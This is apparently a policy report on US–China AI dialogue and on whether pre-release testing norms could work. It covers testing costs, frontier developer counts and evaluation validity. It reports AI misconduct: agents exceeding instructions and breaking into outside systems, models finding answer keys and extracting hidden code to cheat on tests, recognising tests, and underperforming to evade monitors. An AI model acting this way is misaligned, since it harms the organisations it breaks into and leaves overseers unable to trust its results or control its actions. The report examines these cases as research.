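The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

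Official talks devoted to AI resumed only in Trump's second year. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments on AI (gov.cn). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that Washington had promoted deals while Beijing had promoted a doctrine, and that both had claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

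Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described it as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next session was to take place by November. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

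On 10 November, Bessent said in prepared remarks in New York that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event. He called for wider cooperation in trade and technology, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, which attributes the mention of testing to Bessent.

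Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. NDTV reported that the Chinese government had described a pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Trump told the wider summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

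| Subject | American government's written statements | Chinese government's written statements | American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | September | May and September | Yes |
| A channel for serious incidents | September | September | Yes |
| Exchanging practices for testing before release | None found | None found | Bessent, 10 November |
| Keeping AI under human control | None found after Shenzhen | November | Bessent, 10 November |
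| Keeping humans involved in major military operations | None found after Shenzhen | None found after Shenzhen | Bessent, 20 November |

The most relevant item for a testing norm therefore rests on one American official's expectation. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said on 21 November that both governments had confirmed another session for the 27th. As of early December, there is no public evidence that the session took place or that the governments exchanged any test methods there. Gilad Abiri had proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which would have been redundant if the governments had already settled the matter.

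Sceptics can also cite a contributor to China-US Focus, who doubted the value of an incident hotline because earlier crisis channels between China and the United States had worked badly. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have since improved. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (Korea Times, 2026) describes two rounds of military talks in November, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters. But work on a memorandum on preventing accidents has still moved slowly. Both countries clearly want to avoid collisions at sea, so this slow progress is a discouraging precedent for something as disputed as AI testing.

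Optimists can fairly reply that the dialogue is only a few months old. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that summits become valuable when they build enough working mechanisms that presidents don't have to settle every dispute. Those mechanisms barely exist for AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and China has a similar problem in a different form. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can agree to exchange test methods, but other agencies would have to find the methods, approve their release and send people who understood them.

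### Copied models and restricted chips

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This can reproduce some of the strong model's abilities at much lower cost, but the new model may not keep the original's safeguards. Many developers distil their own models to make smaller versions, but most American companies forbid rivals from distilling their models.

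Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that before Trump's visit to Beijing, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and outsiders can't check the account records.

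The accusations affect a testing norm even if nobody can settle them. In the race model, a follower that can copy the leader has a smaller gap to close, which leaves the leader less room for safety. The accusations also make it harder to share test results. A full record of a test contains the model's answers, which can be used for distillation, and some of the most useful records show how a model solved a difficult task. An American developer would have a plausible reason to withhold such records from Chinese testers, just as governments refuse inspectors who might learn too much.

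The United States uses chip controls to keep the gap wide. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power without buying the hardware. The United States already limited direct sales, and the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which Bessent described as Nvidia's second-tier product. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

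In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care, so the controls could make it easier for the United States to test its models. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, and if chips largely determine who leads, the United States could take a few weeks to test a model without losing its lead. Officials can hardly cite that same lead as a reason to refuse the test. But China may be much closer in models than in chips, and a government that fears losing its lead will probably plan as if China is close.

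Beijing sees the chip controls as confirmation that Washington wants to hold China back. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Guo paired "development" with "governance" when he announced the new dialogue. From China's position, a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, and the chip controls would keep widening it. Xi's calls for human control therefore don't imply that China would accept a delay. The United States opposes slowing down because it is ahead, and Trump rejects anything that might "stifle" the technology.

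A further risk is that the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over chips or rare minerals could interrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. But trade negotiators can offer each other things that safety experts can't. A Chinese commitment to test might be worth more to Washington if it came with access to test records, and more to Beijing if it came with some assurance about future chip controls. Neither government has publicly proposed such a bargain.

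### Two kinds of pre-release test

Unlike the US federal government, China already requires some tests before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

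TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the details in 2024. Its document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

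These are real pre-release tests with numerical pass marks, but their results give little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or hack into a power company. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is separate from these tests. The second version, from September 2025, covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It proposed grading risk by how capable the system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework began as guidance, so it does not create a legal test for those risks the way the 2023 rules do for content.

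| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test before release | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | No federal duty |
| Main subject of the official tests | Banned content, discrimination, privacy | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons |
| Models kept for internal use | Outside the 2023 rules | Outside testers see them only if the developer agrees |
| Who tests | The company, then the regulator | The company, and CAISI by agreement |

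American practice is almost the opposite of Chinese practice. CAISI focuses on abilities that threaten national security, but developers submit to its tests voluntarily. The executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating hacking ability, which the Asia Society describes as voluntary, contested and incomplete. China could extend its existing requirements to dangerous abilities, and the United States could make its existing tests compulsory. Neither country would have to create a new kind of institution, though the American change would need political support that Trump has so far refused to give.

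Unequal access complicates any exchange of test results. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without permission, because anyone can download them. It reported that the most secure of these models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese institutes can't run the same kind of test on the leading closed American models, let alone send in embedded evaluators. Beijing could reasonably see an exchange on these terms as a way for Washington to publicise the faults of Chinese products.

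### Where a common test could start

A common test has the best chance where a bad result gives neither country an advantage. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is one such case, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that it worried both countries. Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre on security and strategy, names biological misuse and AI-enabled cyber incidents as shared risks. Chinese specialists quoted by aisafetychina think a broad cooperation framework is unrealistic and recommend narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and parallel exercises on possible incidents.

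A norm on testing for biological misuse looks easier to reach than one on testing for hacking. If a model helps a small group make a pathogen, China and the United States are both in danger, and neither gains an advantage over the other. In Grieco's terms, a test that prevents this leaves the gap between the two states' gains (W − V) roughly where it was, so even a high sensitivity to that gap (k) does little to discourage cooperation. But both governments want hacking ability for themselves, so a high score on a hacking test is both a warning about the model and a measure of national strength.

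Chinese and American institutes could reduce this problem by testing safeguards before abilities. They would test whether a stranger using ordinary tricks can get a model to help with an attack, not how good an attack the model could carry out for its owner. Joint exercises on open models, like those the seismologists' trials suggest, could include such tests. The institutes would not have to share their most dangerous questions, since each could write its own to an agreed specification. Using open models would also avoid the problem of distillation, because anyone can already collect their answers.

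Someone who downloads an open model can often remove its safeguards, so a good test result would be only mildly reassuring. But a common test might help the two governments use the incident channel. Before either can report a "serious" incident, both need an idea of which abilities and failures are serious, and they would need the same definitions to decide which models require a test.

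## What testing costs a developer, and how many developers a norm must bind

People who expect a testing norm to form usually assume that tests are cheap and that only a handful of companies have to agree. Sceptics assume that testing can make a developer lose its lead, and that a developer outside the agreement will soon release an equally capable model. Recent figures suggest that running the tests costs a leading developer very little money, but waiting for the results can hurt it a great deal. They also suggest that few companies are at the frontier, but others are only months behind.

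### What the tests themselves cost

Computing is a small expense. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI gives each model ten attempts, or about $850 per model. Shorter hacking tasks cost about $15 each with Opus 4.6, so a set of 70 would cost a little over $1,000. That estimate is probably too low, because the $15 figure comes from tasks the model always solved, and harder tasks use more computing. But even ten times as much would be a very small expense for a leading developer.

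Skilled people cost more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common kinds of assessment, which also differ in how much work they take:

- A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for one ability that experts think an attacker lacks, such as laboratory skill.
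- A threat simulation has people work through much of an attack, with and without the model, to see how much it helps them.

Automated tests are fairly quick, whereas expert attacks on a model and studies with human volunteers take much longer. A developer well behind the frontier can often stop after the automated tests, so the most expensive tests fall mainly on the leaders, who can best afford them. At an assumed $25,000 per person per month, Apollo's six people at OpenAI would cost $600,000 over their four months.

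A delay can easily cost more than that. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would raise this by 5 per cent. Each week of delay then costs it about $48 million in revenue, so two weeks cost about $96 million and six weeks nearly $290 million. These figures are invented, but even if they overstated the cost of delay a hundredfold, the delay would still cost more than the testers' wages.

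### Two weeks, six weeks and a seven-week lead

Outside testers have often had little time. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, and the Financial Times reported that spring that some testers were getting only days. OpenAI had been much slower to release GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. Two weeks is therefore a realistic length for a hurried outside test. Six weeks would allow a more careful one, and is how long Transluce's review at OpenAI took.

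Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a capability index. On that index, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no model since has led for 100 days. The table shows how much of a lead would remain if one developer delayed its model for a test and its rivals kept to their own schedules.

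| Lead | Without a test | After a two-week hold | After a six-week hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model | 49 days | 35 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 61 days | 47 days | 19 days |
| o1 | 98 days | 84 days | 56 days |
| OpenAI, from September 2024 | 194 days | 180 days | 152 days |

A two-week hold takes 29 per cent of the median lead, and a six-week hold takes 86 per cent. But the median exaggerates the loss, because a company can replace its own leading model, as in the last row. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's o1, so the company led for 194 days in a row. A six-week hold would have taken only 22 per cent of that. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

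Leads are short partly because the top models have such similar scores. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. At the end of May 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 1.5 points of each other. Any one of these developers could have fallen from second place to fourth if it alone had waited six weeks, although few customers would have noticed the difference in ability.

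If all the leading developers waited six weeks, each model would both take and lose the lead six weeks later. Developers would still get new revenue later, but they wouldn't lose ground to rivals that had also waited. How much a developer loses by running a long test therefore depends heavily on whether the others comply, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer acting alone would give up much less with a two-week test.

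### Testing without holding up a release

Testing delays a release less if it starts before the developer is otherwise ready. If a six-week test starts four weeks before that point, the release slips by two weeks, and if it starts six weeks before, the release does not slip at all. This is a practical argument for embedded evaluators. But testers can start only so early. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some tests reveal little until a model has had its later training, and testers cannot properly test unfinished safeguards.

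The developer can also keep building its next model while it waits. If it holds every release for six weeks, each model comes out six weeks late, but the delays do not add up from one model to the next. Pauses in training do add up, because the developer never recovers the time it loses to each one.

The larger risk for a developer is that the test finds a problem. Suppose a two-week test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a problem that takes ten weeks to fix. The average delay is then four weeks, though most developers would wait two weeks and the rest would wait twelve. A duty to test with no agreed consequences would delay a developer by only the two weeks of testing, since it could release the model anyway.

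### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers accepted several delays in 2026 without any law requiring them.

| Developer and date | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
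| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that training on hold until 28 August, but it carried on with other research and with its products, and it launched Astra early in September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring the company's models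 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run them. This cost continues after a pause ends and could eventually exceed the cost of the pause.

The second pause was wider. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. OpenAI later gave a different reason, that a research model had reached the internet through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have begun on about 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company did not announce the resumption until 23 October. Outsiders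 therefore learned of the pause about five days after it began, and of its end three weeks after training had resumed. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known when to resume training.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a test delaying a release. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. This suggests that a leading developer will accept a delay of about that length when it finds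 its own tests convincing.

Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments after its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, but no such incident caused its later delay. On 30 November Amodei said that early training of the next model would start in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue, that more than 100 employees are joining the dozens who have already moved to safety and related work, and that the delay may grow if security is not good enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It did all this within two weeks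 of its stock market debut, when it had good reason to reassure investors about growth.

There is no public sign that any developer stopped because a rival had. Anthropic's August suspension followed its own accidents, and the company kept releasing models in the autumn. OpenAI's leaders responded to Anthropic's November delay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, but announced no delay of their own. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on a common ceiling for their models' abilities until they can monitor them better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that no agreement exists, and that companies could not compare their results on one proposed measure of progress because each uses different data.

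The pauses are strong evidence that some developers will give up weeks of progress, but weaker evidence that they would do so under an international norm. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to start again, and repairing their own security was useful to them whatever their rivals did. If a foreign testing institute told a developer to wait, the developer would have less control and might see less benefit.

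### Counting the frontier developers

How many developers a norm must bind depends on how close to the lead a model must be to count as a frontier model. The scores below come from an Epoch AI table with data up to late May 2026. The last column converts each gap into months at a rate of 15 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 159.4 | 0 |
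| Google | United States | 156.6 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | United States | 156.2 | 2.5 |
| Meta | United States | 155.1 | 3.4 |
| Moonshot | China | 151.6 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | China | 150.2 | 7.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 149.9 | 7.5 |

Four developers, all American, were within four months of the lead. A limit of about eight months adds these three Chinese companies and probably two more, DeepSeek and xAI. CAISI found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3. The total would be nine developers, with five American, four Chinese and none European. Every model that has led since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

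The optimists are right that nine developers is a small number for an international agreement to bind. The number of companies making ozone-depleting chemicals was also small, and the five American AI companies have already signed the White House accord together. But the count of nine was correct only for May, and it excludes models that developers have not released. A threshold based on ability would also have to rise with the frontier, or it would cover more developers every year.

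### How far behind open models are

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and measured how much earlier the leading model had been no better, allowing for error. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and some of the best closed models are never released.

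The British institute separately tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That also implies a lag of about six months.

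These estimates put the lag at roughly the same size but show different trends. The gap in hacking ability has narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap has grown slightly, from three months to four. AISI adds that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of these things reliably, because people keep copies, share them and train them to stop refusing requests. If a test after release finds a problem, the developer can warn others but can't recall the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability.

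### Whether a leaders' norm would outlast the lag

A four-month lag is about 17 weeks. If the leaders held every release for a six-week test and open developers did no testing, the best open model would still be about 11 weeks behind what the leaders were selling, so open competitors would give the leaders little reason to abandon the norm. The norm would not collapse when an open model caught up with a leader's older model, because each new model opens a new gap. The greater danger is that one of the leaders would break the norm, since they are often only weeks apart. Followers would seriously threaten it if their lag fell to about the length of the test.

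The protection would end long before the norm did. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, the leading developers can restrict access to it, but current estimates suggest that an open model will have a similar ability four to seven months later. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to fix weaknesses in software. A long hold would shorten their preparation, from 17 weeks to 11 in this example, unless the developer gave them access during the tests. For biological misuse, a few months may be too short to develop and distribute a treatment.

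A norm among the leading American developers could therefore hold for years and still delay each danger by only a few months. To do more, it would also have to bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish the weights of their strongest models, and any newcomer that catches up with them.

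## Whether tests can measure what a norm needs

Even a norm that bound all of these developers would depend on its tests. Suppose an agreement lets a developer release a model only if it scores below 50 per cent on a hacking test. The rule works only if two competent testers would get about the same score, and if that score helps predict what the model will do when other people use it. Recent results cast doubt on both conditions.

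### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if competent people get about the same result when they repeat it. The Network's first joint exercise fell short of this when two institutes got maths scores 6.5 points apart for the same model.

Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of construct validity in BrowseComp, which tests how well models research answers on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like test questions, worked out which test they came from, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore partly measured its skill at finding answer keys.

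A test has external validity if its results hold outside the test. Britain's AI Security Institute studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the sycophancy it measured differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. The results of a test made up only of questions would therefore not hold for users who state opinions.

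A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Europe's code of practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have both external and internal validity. Internal validity means that a result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test.

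### When the setup decides the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out for itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, from different setups. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did.

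| Reasoning effort | Standard setup, % | Setup with OpenAI's tools, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With OpenAI's tools and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect in July, when its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its claim that settings can raise scores substantially.

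ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had done this when it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent.

Puzzle games aren't dangerous, but a hacking test could produce the same kind of gap. If an agreement set its limit at 80 per cent without naming a setup, a model like Astra would be above the limit in one setup and below it in another. For a danger threshold, testers should use the strongest setup that a determined attacker could put together, since an attacker has no reason to use a weaker one. They would need the developer's help to find that setup, and it would change as people built better tools.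 A model could pass in September and fail in December without any change to its weights, and a norm that required only one test per model would miss the failure.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts.

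| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30 per cent (6 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (6 of 12) if testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 per cent (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. Under these three rules, the model's time horizon is shorter than the tasks, equal to their length, and longer.

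Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model for an ability the task wasn't meant to test, although finding hidden files is a useful skill for a hacker. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

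An agreement would have to settle in advance how tests are scored and who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a horizon of 16 hours and cheating counts as failure. If the developer must show that its model is below the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol fails, because its true horizon could be as long as 40 hours. If a regulator must show that the model is above the limit, the model passes, because its horizon could be as short as 5 hours. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for more precise tests if they bear the burden, but benefit from imprecise ones if regulators bear it.

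METR still reached a conclusion about danger, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Experts in another country could reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same evidence.

### Flawed and worn-out tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with hidden checks that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI assembled it carefully in 2024, having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers then used it widely to report progress.

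OpenAI later examined 138 problems, out of the 500, that one of its models had often failed to solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of them had serious faults. The most common fault was a check that required a detail the instructions had not mentioned, such as a particular function name. About 82 problems were therefore faulty, or 16 per cent of the full set. If correct answers failed on all of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best model had already scored 80.9 per cent.

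Other errors raised scores. The tasks came from public software projects, which AI developers also use for training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. After auditing that test too, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249, so the audit itself was not perfectly reliable. On the lower count, 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3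 per cent must have passed some broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

The same error can be harmless in one test and dangerous in another. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of hacking skill looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may delay a release needlessly. But memorising the right responses to a test of its safeguards makes a model look safer than it is.

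Tests also become saturated, meaning the top models all score too highly for the results to distinguish them. OpenAI stopped using two older tests for Astra for this reason, both of which measured how well models resist hostile instructions hidden in material they read. Governments would probably need longer than eight months to amend a treaty, so an agreement that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. Naming a body that can replace tests would be safer. That body could slow saturation by keeping its questions secret, but governments that had not seen the questions would have to trust whoever wrote them.

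### Models that recognise a test

A good test result may be misleading if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied training meant to stop models from misbehaving covertly. According to a summary by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers reduced the models' attention to being tested and fell when they encouraged it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

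Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

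Other figures from 2026 concern how often models recognise that they are being tested without being asked. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of such recognition on about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found awareness of testing in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic describes the rate in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". These studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared.

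It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, and a study finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, similarly argues that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Still, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

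Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how this could affect a threshold. If a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs but 20 percentage points more often in real use, its true rate is 25 per cent. With an agreed limit of 10 per cent, it would pass the test even though its true rate is over the limit. More runs of the same test would not help, because they would only measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely.

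Tests of ability are also vulnerable, because a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform undetected. But a model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. An agreement can therefore require safeguards when a model demonstrates an ability, provided testers check how it succeeded. A model's failure to show an ability is a much weaker reason to allow its release.

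### Danger thresholds that do not match

The leading developers already have danger thresholds but define them differently. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI applied to Astra, with the thresholds Anthropic used in 2025, before it rewrote its policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Lower level: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Higher level: breaks into many well-protected systems without human guidance | No formal threshold |
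| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: helps novices make known threats. Higher: helps experts make new ones, or makes a threat without human help | Lower: helps people with basic technical training. Higher: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| AI research | Lower: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Higher: fully automates the research | Lower: fully automates the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. Higher: dramatically speeds up progress |

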